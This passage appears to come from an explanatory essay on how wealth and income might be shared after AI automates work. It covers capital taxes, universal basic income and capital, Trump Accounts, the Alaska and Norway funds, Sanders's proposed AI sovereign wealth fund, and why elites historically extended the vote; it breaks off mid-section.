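Almost all of this concerns shares of the total. Everyone could become richer while inequality grew, especially if wages rose or goods became cheaper. If everything cost a tenth of what it does now, the $4,000 a year that $100,000 of capital earns at 4 percent would buy what $40,000 buys today, and someone could live on it. But land would probably not become cheaper, and even at those prices a person with no wage and no capital would need help.

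AI might also make private markets more open, by making secret technology easier to value or by making it cheaper to pool many small savings into one large fund. Trammell and Patel think this could narrow the gap in returns but probably not close it, and it would not help people who have no savings.

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt that today's ranking of rich and poor would last forever. He was replying to an essay in which everyone gets the same return from equally good AI advisers, so wealth gaps stay fixed.

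Some of his reasons are bleak, such as the possibility that AI will kill everyone. Others suggest that inequality might matter less. There may be little left to buy except prestige goods, or people may live in virtual worlds where they can be as rich as they like. The rich might also move to other planets, since the galaxy has about 400 billion stars and there are only about 3,000 billionaires. Most people would then never meet anyone much richer than themselves.

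Large families break up fortunes, but he doubts that this will matter much, because some rich people will have few children. He adds that a high return makes a fortune easier to split. At 10 percent, an unspent fortune grows 17-fold in 30 years, so each of four children would inherit more than four times what their parents started with.

People could also save part of a universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone. Alexander imagines a payment of $50,000 a year and investments that grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invested half of the payment would have $25 million after a year, while friends who invested nothing would still have only their $50,000 a year.

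Even at an ordinary return of 10 percent, saving $25,000 a year would produce about $4.1 million in 30 years. People who began with nothing could overtake families that spent their capital, which fits Trammell and Patel's prediction that patient savers will end up with most of the wealth. But people could save that much only if the payment were well above what they needed to live on.

Alexander thinks it "pretty likely" that governments will intervene. Voters who oppose wealth taxes now, while the economy depends on private investment, might feel differently about taxing immortal plutocrats who did no work. Taxes that kept the after-tax return on large fortunes below the growth rate of the economy would eventually level them. If the return was 10 percent, growth was 8 percent and a tax took 3 percent of a fortune each year, even an owner who spent nothing would see his fortune halve relative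 to the economy in about 75 years.

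## Could taxes and transfers replace wages?

If wages disappeared, a government could tax the income from capital and pay the money out to everyone. There would be enough income for this, but collecting the tax would be harder because owners can move their capital abroad or stop adding to it. As long as people still have jobs, less capital also means lower wages.

### A tax on capital income, paid out equally

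Growiec and colleagues compare redistributive policies with a single equation. A person's disposable income is whatever taxes leave of their wages, their capital income and their income from owning AI, plus an equal payment from the state. When nearly all income is capital income, and the government pays out everything it collects, this reduces to

income = (1 − t) × own capital income + t × average capital income

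where t is the tax rate. If the average is 100 and t is 40 percent, someone who owns nothing receives 40. Someone with a capital income of 1,000 pays 400, gets 40 back and keeps 640. Anyone with exactly the average pays 40 and receives 40.

This tax also lowers the Gini coefficient by 40 percent, because it shrinks the income gap between any two people by 40 percent and leaves average income unchanged. If the American coefficient rose to 0.75 when wages disappeared, the tax would bring it down to 0.45, close to today's pre-redistribution level of 0.42. If it rose to 0.95, getting back to 0.42 would take a tax of about 56 percent.

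The formula leaves out the government's other expenses. American tax revenue is now about 25 percent of GDP (Korinek and Lockwood 2026, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*). A government that kept spending that share on other things would need a tax rate of 65 percent to pay everyone 40 percent of GDP per person, although the payment could replace some current spending, such as pensions.

In one respect, high taxes would do less harm than they do now. Economists worry about them today mainly because people may work less, which wouldn't matter if machines did all the work. (Growiec and colleagues note that trials of universal basic income, or UBI, have generally found only small effects on work anyway, though no country has adopted a UBI permanently.)

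The payment also has to grow. If average capital income rose by 8 percent a year, it would go from 100 to 1,600 in 36 years. A payment fixed at 40 would then be only 2.5 percent of the average, too little to reduce inequality much. Growiec and colleagues therefore want to index the payment to total capital income. They expect owners to lobby for slower increases, which would allow a lower tax rate.

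Linking the payment to prices or wages would not be enough. A pension linked to wages would collapse if wages did. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) calculate in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* that benefits linked to either prices or wages shrink relative to the economy as automation proceeds.

### Why not tax wages or AI software?

Governments now rely heavily on taxing work. Bastani and colleagues estimate that EU countries take 37.0 percent of labour income and 19.6 percent of capital income, so every €100 that moves from wages to capital income costs governments about €17 in revenue. In their main scenario, automation makes the EU economy 12 percent larger, but budget deficits grow by nearly 1 percent of output because public services are assumed to expand with demand. If governments held services at their present level, deficits would shrink. Workers receive about 52 percent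 of the EU's output. If all of that went to owners instead and tax rates stayed the same, governments would lose revenue worth about 9 percent of output.

Higher taxes on wages could not make up the loss. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that such a tax can raise, as a share of output, is

labour share ÷ (1 + e × labour share)

where e measures how strongly people cut their hours when a tax lowers their take-home pay. If e is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output when the labour share is 60 percent. If the labour share falls to 4.5 percent, the maximum is 4.4 percent of output, and raising it would take a tax rate of about 98 percent.

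Growiec and colleagues also expect taxes on AI software, such as a "token tax" on the small units of text that AI models process, to achieve little in the long run. In their model, production needs both thinking, which people or software can supply, and physical capital such as computers and robots. Software is easy to copy onto any computer, so it becomes abundant, and scarce hardware limits output. Hardware owners then receive nearly all the income.

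They think a token tax could work well in the short run, perhaps even better than a capital tax, because so few people own AI companies. It also seems less certain to fail in the long run than a wage tax. If one company had a model that nobody could match, it could keep charging a high price, and the government could keep taxing that income.

In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), the same three economists give another reason to tax AI. They find that the tax becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones, and they think this could happen soon.

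### Cash, services or shares

A government could also provide for people without giving them cash. With universal basic services, it would offer everyone free food, housing, health care and other necessities. With universal basic capital (UBC), it would give each person income-earning assets to hold in their own name.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks such proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens. Private philanthropy gives the least, followed by UBI, sovereign wealth funds and UBC. The most control comes from UBC with "kill switches", which would let each citizen shut down some machines, much as workers can withdraw their labour in a strike.

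| | What people receive | Who owns the capital | What control citizens have |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | Cash | Private owners | They elect the governments that tax and regulate companies |
| Universal basic services | Free necessities | Private owners, apart from what the state uses to provide the services | Much the same as under UBI |
| UBC | Assets and the income from them | Citizens, for their part of it | They can also vote as shareholders, and dividends reach them wherever the company moves |

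Basic services have no separate place in the ordering. They differ from UBI mainly in that the state decides what people consume.

The argument for giving people cash rather than capital is that they can choose for themselves. They can buy shares with their UBI if they want capital, or spend it all if they trust the government to keep paying. Trammell and Ho give several reasons a government might hand out capital anyway. People might save too little or invest badly, and large investors can get better returns than small ones. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone, including people who would not have bought shares themselves, from a few owners with too much power.

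UBC could produce the same incomes as a capital tax that funds an equal payment to everyone. If the state took 40 percent of all capital and divided it equally, a person with nothing would again have 40. Growiec and colleagues prefer UBC partly because it transfers the capital itself, leaving owners less to hide or move abroad later. But they warn that people must not be able to sell their holdings. Someone who sold their share and spent the money would have nothing again, and the buyer would own more capital. UBI has a similar problem if people can borrow against future payments, but a government could forbid such borrowing.

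They also argue that UBC keeps up with the growing capital stock automatically, but that requires somebody to reinvest enough of the return. A holding that pays out its whole return becomes a smaller share of that stock, and one that keeps pace with the economy may pay out very little at first. Under a capital tax, private owners reinvest, so people can spend the whole payment. The state would also have to keep adding shares in new companies to people's UBC holdings, or those holdings would represent a shrinking part of the economy.

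Since July 2026, the US Treasury has opened investment accounts called Trump Accounts for most American children, and it offers a $1,000 deposit to those born from 2025 to 2028 (Tronco 2026, *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account*). Until the child turns 18, the money must stay in low-cost index funds and the family can't withdraw it. The account then becomes an ordinary retirement account, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Bessent*.

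The accounts still hold little money. Their total passed $9 billion by December, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). That is about $130 for each of the nearly 70 million accounts, more than half of which were empty. A parent has to claim the account and apply for the $1,000, and only about a quarter of eligible children had received it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* estimate in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026). The scheme is only five months old, but the low take-up suggests that Trammell and Ho are right to worry about leaving such decisions to individuals.

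The government's calculator projects that $1,000 could become $243,000 by age 55, but this assumes a return of more than 10 percent every year. At 7 percent, it would become about $41,000, which would bring in $1,650 a year at 4 percent, before adjusting for inflation. People can also contribute up to $5,000 a year, so children of richer parents will probably end up with much more. Unlike the UBC that Growiec and colleagues have in mind, the accounts eventually let their owners spend the capital.

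### Capital can leave

Investors may go elsewhere if a country taxes capital heavily. Trammell and Patel think full automation would make it easier for them to leave, even when they can't physically move their capital.

Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its tax, so she puts all her returns into the other. If she earns 5 percent a year, she will have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after about eight years. If she earns 100 percent a year, it will take about seven months.

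She can move even faster if her machines wear out or become obsolete quickly, because she can build the replacements abroad. Trammell and Patel contrast the old rule of thumb that capital loses 5 to 10 percent of its value a year with an estimate of 30 percent for the chips used in AI. A country where investors stopped replacing machines would lose half of its capital in about 13 years at 5 percent, and in two years at 30 percent.

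Companies now have to operate where they can find workers with the right skills. Robot factories would not need those workers, so an almost empty country could attract them with low taxes. Some might even operate in international waters or in space, outside any country's tax system.

Countries could agree on a common tax, but a country that refused to join could attract everyone else's capital. Today, big countries can often force tax havens to cooperate. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30 percent tax on US payments to foreign banks that failed to report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Tax havens are vulnerable to such threats because their small populations limit their economies. Trammell and Patel warn that if robots did the work, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined and be able to threaten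 anyone who tried to punish it. They have some hope that AI could help countries monitor one another and keep their promises.

Growiec and colleagues also discuss a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Countries would limit the production of robots and computers, sell permits to build them, and give the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Companies would pay before they built anything, so they would find it harder to hide the income later. But the proposal also requires countries to agree and to inspect one another's factories.

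### Slower growth and lower wages

Owners could still save less even if a tax were worldwide. Trammell and Patel accept that this would do more damage in a fully automated economy than it does now. Growth in rich countries currently comes mainly from better technology, so a lower saving rate makes people poorer but does not slow growth permanently. If growth came from machines building more machines, less saving would slow growth for as long as the tax lasted.

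For example, if capital earns 10 percent a year and owners reinvest 80 percent of their income, the economy grows by 8 percent a year. If a 40 percent tax pays for a UBI that people spend, and owners still reinvest 80 percent of what they have left, growth falls to 4.8 percent. With a 20 percent tax, growth is 6.4 percent. People with no capital start with a payment of 40 under the higher tax and 20 under the lower one. After about 46 years the payment is larger under the lower tax, but that is a long time to wait for someone who can't live on 20.

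Albrecht's objection concerns the years before full automation, when people still earn wages. He argues that if a tax pushes the return on capital below what savers require, they let the capital stock shrink until machines are scarce enough to earn more. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall.

A tax on capital income can reduce wages by more than it raises in revenue. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1, machines lose 6 percent of their value a year, and savers require a 4 percent return after tax. If capital income net of depreciation is taxed at 40 percent, machines must earn 6.7 percent after depreciation for savers to keep 4. The capital stock shrinks by a third, output falls to 85 and wages fall to 51. Workers lose almost 9 in wages and the tax raises about 7, so they are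 worse off even if they receive all the revenue.

Albrecht adds that a tax shrinks the capital stock more when capital can more easily replace labor. An agreement between countries would prevent capital flight, but people could still respond to the tax by saving less.

This is a serious argument against very high capital taxes while most people still live on wages. But it depends on savers refusing to accept a lower return, which Albrecht uses as a benchmark, not a factual claim. If the very rich keep saving because they like having wealth, as Fornaro and Wolf assume, owners will bear more of the tax. The argument also weakens as wages shrink, since someone who earns no wages can't lose them and would be harmed mainly by slower growth in the payment.

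### Taxing spending, inheritances and land

A flat tax on consumption would be less of a deterrent to saving than a tax on capital income. An owner with $100 can spend it now, or invest it at 10 percent and spend $110 next year. If a consumption tax raises all prices by half, her money buys about $67 worth of goods now or $73 worth next year, so waiting still gets her 10 percent more. A 40 percent tax on capital income would leave her with $106 next year, so waiting would get her only 6 percent more.

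Korinek and Lockwood show that, in an economy without wages, a constant consumption tax works like a one-off tax on existing wealth. Consumption taxes usually fall most heavily on the poor, who spend a larger share of their income, but an equal payment to everyone can more than offset this. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the United States could raise all its present tax revenue with a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent, since consumption is about two thirds of total income.

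A consumption tax would raise less if owners invested most of their income. In the example with 8 percent growth, they consume only 20 of every 100 in income, so the tax could transfer at most 20 to other people, whatever its rate. An owner who reinvested everything would pay nothing, and her share of the economy would keep growing. Trammell and Patel therefore still want to tax capital, to spread ownership and the power that comes with it. They also worry that rich people would postpone their spending if they expected a later government to cut the consumption tax.

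Korinek and Lockwood also argue that a consumption tax would leave much of the economy's output untaxed if AI systems came to use it for purposes other than human consumption. In that case, they propose taxing the AI systems' capital directly. In their simple model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent a year.

Trammell and Patel particularly favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn child. People seem to care less about money for their heirs than about money they will spend themselves, and about half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Taxing inheritances should therefore reduce saving by less than other capital taxes do. But an inheritance tax raises nothing until the owner dies, so it would work slowly if people lived much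 longer.

An advantage of taxing land is that owners can't move it abroad and the tax doesn't reduce its supply. But the tax can't be higher than the rent. If a field brings in $8,000 a year and the tax is $9,000, nobody will want to own it. Natural resources account for only about 5 percent of all income, so taxing them could pay for a UBI of at most about 5 percent of average income. The limit is higher if it includes city land, and it could rise a great deal if solar panels and robot factories eventually filled the world.

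How much 5 percent is worth depends on how much the economy grows. If the economy became 20 times as large with the same population, 5 percent of its income would equal all of today's income. A land tax could then give everyone today's average income, although it would hardly reduce inequality, and land might have become much more expensive.

### Countries without AI companies

A country whose people own no AI companies has less to tax. Bastani and colleagues point out that income paid to foreign owners escapes the country's consumption tax, and also escapes its capital tax if countries tax owners according to where they live. The country could instead tax the income where the robots operate, but investors might then move their capital elsewhere.

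It could also tax what its residents buy, including AI services from abroad. Korinek and Lockwood suggest collecting token taxes and taxes on digital services through the existing value-added tax, and applying them only to final consumers so that businesses could keep using AI without paying extra. But this might bring in little foreign money. If a resident pays $100 for an AI subscription and the government adds a $20 tax, the resident pays the full $20 unless the company lowers its price. The tax would then mostly move money from some residents to others.

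Taxes on land, minerals and radio spectrum can reach foreign owners more reliably than taxes on assets that owners can move abroad. This would matter in a country with as much foreign ownership as South Africa. Growiec and colleagues add that electricity is easy to tax because meters already record its use, though too high a tax could drive data centres away.

A country with little sought-after land or energy would depend on investments its people had already made abroad, perhaps through a public fund, or on help from richer countries. Trammell and Patel think such help would be even more valuable than it is today, but they consider the hope of getting it "even more utopian".

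## Could a public wealth fund support a whole population?

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for public services or payments to citizens. A state that owns shares receives a share of the profits like any other shareholder, so it depends less on taxing owners who might leave. The best-known funds, in Alaska and Norway, both began with oil revenue. Norway's could cover about half of a modest living income for every resident, and Alaska's about a third, though Alaskans receive much less than that in cash. The AI fund that the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 would initially cover about 5 percent of such an income.

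What a fund can pay follows from a short formula:

payment per person = payout rate × value of the fund ÷ number of people

A fund can keep paying forever only if its payouts don't exceed its return after inflation. To give everyone the $20,000 a year that the farmhand needs, it would have to hold $500,000 per person at a payout rate of 4 percent, or $667,000 at 3 percent.

Most shares also carry votes, so the fund's managers can help choose a company's directors and decide other shareholder questions. They have little power if the fund owns 1 percent of the company and a great deal if it owns half.

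### Alaska's dividend

Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties, mostly from oil, into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state can invest this principal but not spend it. The earnings go into a reserve that the legislature can spend by a simple majority, as APFC, the state corporation that manages the fund, noted when it released its 2025 annual report.

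The fund held $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026, including $4.0 billion that the state had committed to its next yearly budget, according to APFC (2026). *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that nearly 600,000 people qualified for that year's dividend. The fund therefore held about $153,000 for each of them, including about $6,700 committed to the budget.

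Residents received $1,200, including a $200 energy relief payment, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). A family of four would have received $4,800, a useful sum, but a single person who needs $20,000 a year could live on $1,200 for only three weeks. Most of the money withdrawn from the fund goes to state services. The fund pays for 50 to 60 percent of state operations, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

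Alaska's dividend used to follow a formula that gave residents about half of the fund's average yearly income over five years. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money. The state's supreme court upheld the veto a year later because the dividend, like other spending, needs the legislature's approval each year. The formula is still law, but legislators have settled the amount in budget negotiations since 2017, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024).

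Alaska's Permanent Fund paid residents $1,884 each in 2014. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the smallest ever after inflation, although the governor had proposed about $3,900 (KMXT, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). According to Keithley, who campaigns against the cuts, the dividend formula would also have paid about $3,900 in 2026 (*PFD cuts leave money on the table*, 2026).

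Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax, so cutting the dividend is an easy way to balance the budget. Keithley quotes the economist Matthew Berman calling the cut "the most regressive tax ever proposed". Losing $2,700 takes more than 13 percent of a $20,000 income, but little more than 1 percent of a $200,000 income.

Voters have had some influence over the dividend. Legislators have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020, according to the Juneau Empire. But even though nearly every voter in Alaska gains from the dividend, it has fallen to less than a third of the amount set by the formula.

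Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied how Alaska's dividend affected work in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), comparing the state with a weighted mix of others that had resembled it before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people in work, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Employment may have held up because people spent their dividends locally, which created jobs. Berman and Random Reamey estimated in *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (2016) that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line each year. These studies are good evidence about payments of one or two thousand dollars, but people might respond very differently to a payment they could live on.

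### Norway's spending rule

Norway puts all of the state's net income from oil and gas into its fund and each year uses money from the fund to cover the deficit in the rest of the budget, according to the Norwegian government's *Executive summary* of its policy for the fund. Since 1996 the state has paid in 6,285 billion kroner and withdrawn 687 billion. The investments have earned 15,210 billion, more than twice what the state paid in (Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*). After inflation and costs, the return has averaged 4.5 percent a year since 1998.

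Norway's oil fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about 3.9 million kroner for each of Norway's roughly 5.6 million residents. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, puts the value at more than $390,000 per citizen.

Norwegian politicians have agreed to spend, on average, only the fund's expected return after inflation, which they estimate at about 3 percent. The government can spend more in hard times and less in good ones (Norges Bank Investment Management, *The fund in brief*). It expects to spend 579 billion kroner in 2026, or 2.7 percent of the fund (Ministry of Finance, *The Revised National Budget*, 2026). It has proposed spending 608.4 billion in 2027, again 2.7 percent (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*,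 2026).

At Zuckerman's valuation, 2.7 percent is about $10,500 per person. The money pays for public services and pensions rather than a cheque to each Norwegian. In *Fiscal policy in 2026*, the Norwegian government expected it to cover 26.8 percent of budget expenditure. A Norwegian without wages could not live on a fund of this size, although cheap health care and free schools reduce her expenses.

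Norway also has the advantage of continuing oil income. In the first half of 2026, the state paid 94 billion kroner into the fund and withdrew nothing, because its oil income exceeded what it needed for the budget. The rule has therefore not yet had a long test without new oil money.

A government that relies on a fund also depends on share prices. The value of Norway's fund fell by 670 billion kroner in the third quarter of 2026, more than the 608 billion the government planned to spend from it in the whole year. Investment losses accounted for only 278 billion of the fall, and a stronger krone probably explains most of the rest. If the fund lost 40 percent of its value and the government still spent 608 billion, it would be spending 4.6 percent of what remained. The OECD economist Hansjörg Blöchliger notes that withdrawals already finance a steadily rising share of public spending, and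 that Norwegians are debating whether to add another limit on them.

Norway's central bank, which manages the fund, voted its shares on 75,757 resolutions at 6,899 shareholder meetings in the first half of 2026. But the fund owns only about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, spread over some 7,200 companies, and it invests only outside Norway. The Norwegian state therefore has little control over most of these companies and is rarely their main regulator.

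### The AI funds proposed in 2026

The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Sanders introduced on 18 June, would instead impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of large AI companies, paid in shares rather than cash. The tax would cover AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics, according to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. A company would owe the tax if it took in at least $200 million a year from these activities, and newer companies would owe it once they reached that threshold. Companies with other businesses would have to split them off, so that the public would own half of the AI business only.

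Sen. Bernie Sanders' proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would transfer 5 percent of its market value to the Treasury each year, for direct payments to the public and spending on things like health care, education and housing. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the fund's initial value at $7 trillion and says it could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year.

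The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans. At a more cautious 4 percent, each would get about $820. But paying either amount would use all of the money withdrawn, leaving nothing for health care or housing.

In effect, each American would gain a claim on shares worth about $20,600. Someone who already owned $41,200 of AI shares would lose half of them and come out even. The great majority of Americans own less than that and would gain, including the more than two fifths of families who own no shares.

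Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The general idea has much broader support. President Trump has proposed that the government take stakes in AI companies, without saying how large. Fortune reports that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favours a sovereign wealth fund, while his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would rather put the shares into children's existing Trump Accounts. Vice President Vance has said that Trump prefers "pre-distribution" to handing out cash (Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*).

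AI companies have also suggested public funds. The bill's summary quotes OpenAI's paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including those with no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". It also quotes Anthropic's proposal for national funds with stakes in AI. Sanders presents both as support for his bill, but a company can favour a public fund without wanting to give it half of its shares. If companies gave up 5 percent of their shares instead of 50, the fund would start with $700 billion and could pay each American about $80 a year at a 4 percent return.

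### How large would a fund have to be?

The table shows what the three funds could provide. Alaska's figures are per dividend recipient, and the last row compares each fund's total spending with $20,000 a year.

| | Alaska | Norway | Sanders's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets per person | $153,000 | $390,000 | $20,600 |
| Share spent each year | 4.4% | 2.7% | 5% |
| Spending per person | $6,700 | $10,500 | $1,030 |
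| Cash per person | $1,200 | None | Up to $1,030 |
| Part of a living income | 33% | 53% | 5% |

Paying 340 million people $20,000 each would cost $6.8 trillion a year. At a payout rate of 5 percent, the fund would need $136 trillion, about 19 times what Sanders's fund would start with. At 4 percent it would need $170 trillion, which is 87 percent of everything American households now own, including their homes.

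Norway's fund shows how hard it would be to support a whole population by buying shares. It owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares on behalf of 5.6 million people. An American fund with as much per person would have to own about 90 percent, and under Norway's spending rule it would still pay only about half of a living income. Other countries could not all do the same, because few shares would be left to buy.

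So a fund could not replace everyone's wages with today's capital at today's returns. But today's economy still needs workers, and most of its income goes to them. If AI took over their work, much of that income would go to owners of capital, including the fund. The fund would grow as wages disappeared, which is the best argument for setting one up early.

The American economy now produces about $32 trillion a year. Paying everyone $20,000 a year would take $6.8 trillion, or a little over 4 percent of total income if the economy became five times as large. If all of that income went to capital and owners reinvested 80 percent of it, a fund that reinvested the same share would have to own about 21 percent of all capital to make the payments. That is a lot, but no longer absurd. The difficult period would come earlier, when many people had already lost their wages and the fund was still small.

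Sanders's fund could also grow much larger without owning more of the AI companies. If their shares rose enough for the fund to grow 20 percent a year after payouts, it would reach $136 trillion in about 16 years. The companies would then have to be worth twice that, $272 trillion, which is considerably more than all American household wealth today.

### A government that owns half of the companies it regulates

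Norway's fund is mostly a way to earn money, but Sanders also wants to give the public some control over AI. "The American people must have the ability to slow it down," he said. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares to block decisions that hurt people and push for ones that help them. The president would nominate the members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party, and there would be a seat for labour and one for an AI safety expert.

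American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that putting the federal government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. Politicians might press companies to build data centres in closely contested states or to hire a senator's friends. The commission's limit of four members per party would help, but a president with a friendly majority on it would have great influence over the country's most powerful companies. If the fund held non-voting shares instead, there would be less opportunity for abuse, but the public would lose the control over AI that Sanders wants it to have.

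A government that makes money from AI companies might also regulate them too gently. If a safety rule reduced the companies' value by 10 percent, the fund would lose $700 billion and everyone's yearly payment would fall by about $100. Voters might then oppose a rule that protected them. Zuckerman suspects a fund would suit the companies because it could protect them from regulation and competition.

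The government already has some of this conflict of interest, since it collects 21 percent of corporate profits in tax and owns a large stake in the chipmaker Intel. But most people would notice a smaller cheque from the fund, whereas they don't notice when corporate tax revenue falls.

The fund could also weaken competition, because it would own half of every large AI company. If one company cut its prices and took customers from another, the fund would gain on one holding and lose on the other, and the lower prices would leave it with less overall. It would earn more if the companies stopped competing. Sanders's bill directs the commissioners to promote fair competition, but that may not be enough when higher prices would also raise everyone's dividend.

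### Losses, new companies and other countries

The companies might never be worth as much as investors now expect. Zuckerman points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to make a profit, and that the AI industry is spending hundreds of billions of investors' dollars on computers and energy. Sanders's office replies that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. It is true that the government would not have paid for the shares, but anyone who depended on the dividend would lose income. If the shares lost half their value, a payment of $1,030 would fall to $515.

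Even without a crash, it may be hard to pay out 5 percent of the value of companies that make no profit, since they have no spare cash for dividends. The fund would then have to raise the money another way, most obviously by selling shares. If it sold 5 percent of its shares each year, its stake in each company would fall from 50 to 25 percent in about 14 years. However, some companies that sell computing infrastructure are very profitable, and their dividends could cover part of the payout.

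Critics quoted by The Center Square say the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill tries to prevent such moves by still applying the tax to a company that leaves if people in the United States continue to run it or if most of its shareholders stay the same. But this rule would not stop people from starting new AI companies in other countries.

The bill is more like a permanent tax on success in AI than a one-off tax, because it also applies to future companies. A tax on existing companies comes too late to discourage their founders, but a future founder would know that she would lose half of her company when its yearly AI sales reached $200 million. An investor who hoped for a tenfold gain could expect only fivefold, and might not invest at all.

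A national fund also does nothing for people in other countries. Sanders says AI draws on "the collective knowledge of humanity", which seems to give the rest of humanity a claim. If the fund's 5 percent were split among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would get about $43 a year. The bill might even make some foreigners poorer. Norway's fund holds more than half of its shares in North American companies, and it would presumably have to hand over half of its stakes in the AI businesses among them.

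Other countries could set up their own funds and buy shares in American companies, as Norway has done. But countries without oil would have to raise the money through taxes or borrowing, and the poorest could afford to invest very little.

### A fund that owns part of everything

Several of these objections would be weaker if a fund owned a small part of every company instead of half of a few. Such a fund would not need AI companies to be profitable. As with the railways, most of the profit from AI might go to the companies that use it, and the fund would own part of those too. Its returns would still depend partly on AI, because technology companies make up so much of the market. They account for about 32 percent of the Norwegian fund's shares.

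A broad fund would also gain less from high AI prices. If an AI company charged other businesses $10 billion more, the fund would gain on its shares in that company but lose on its shares in the customers. The fund would still gain from rules that favoured companies over workers or consumers, so the conflict over regulation would remain. But it would have no special reason to protect AI companies at the expense of everyone else.

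A government that owned, say, 10 percent of each company without voting rights would have little power to interfere. Its position would be much like that of a government that taxed profits at 10 percent. The main difference is that it would already own the shares. A later government could not end the income just by cutting a tax rate, but it could sell the shares, or spend the dividends on something else, as Alaska does.

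Acquiring the shares is the harder problem. Norway used oil money, but the United States runs a deficit. Zuckerman reports that economists on both the left and the right have warned that an American fund would mean more debt. The government could still profit from borrowing to buy shares if they returned more than the interest on the debt. If it borrowed $7 trillion at 4 percent and the shares returned 7 percent, it would make $210 billion a year after interest, or about $620 per person. In a year when the shares lost value, it would still owe the interest.

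A tax payable in shares, like Sanders's but at a lower rate and on all large companies, would avoid the borrowing. It would fall on more people, including anyone with a retirement account, so it would probably face more opposition. But each owner would lose much less than half of their stake, and nobody would have to decide which companies count as AI.

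## Would people without economic weight keep the political power to claim a share?

A government can cut or end payments from a tax or public fund. Alaska's legislators have cut the state's dividend even though nearly every voter gains from it. People with no wages and little property would depend on such payments for food, so they would need a way to make the government keep paying. Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggested that they could vote or revolt, but people won the vote and staged past revolts in economies that relied on them as workers and soldiers.

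### Why elites gave away the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that rich minorities in the nineteenth century gave poorer people the vote, even though those voters would tax them, because they feared a revolution.

Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which the poor majority receives 30 and a rich elite 70 (the numbers are invented). A revolution would destroy half the economy, but the poor would share the remaining 50, which is more than the 30 they receive now. The elite could prevent a revolution by handing over 25 a year. The poor would then have 55, and the elite would keep 45 instead of losing everything.

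But the poor have little reason to trust such a promise. They can revolt only at certain times, such as during a recession or after a lost war. If that happens in one year out of ten, the elite can pay the 25 in that year and stop once the danger has passed. The poor would then receive an average of 32.5 a year, much less than 50, so they revolt while they can. Giving them the vote makes the promise credible, because the majority can then award itself the 25 every year.

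If the poor could revolt in nine years out of ten, the elite would have to pay them almost every year. The poor would average 52.5, and they could accept money without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, introduced a welfare state without extending the vote, while Britain and France extended it.

Britain fits the model well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the electoral reform of 1831, told Parliament that nobody was more opposed to universal suffrage than he was. Riots had spread through the English countryside the year before, and his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Parliament extended the vote further in 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927.

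### What automation does to the bargain

Acemoglu and Robinson's first model assumes that a revolution always succeeds. In their later work it can fail, and the elite can choose repression, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) explains in its background paper for the Nobel prize that the two shared with Simon Johnson. In a simplified version, the elite gives way if

cost of conceding < cost of strikes + chance that a revolt succeeds × loss if it does

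In the example, conceding costs the elite 25 and a successful revolt would cost it 70. The table adds the assumptions that strikes would cost the elite 10 and that a revolt has a 30 percent chance of succeeding.

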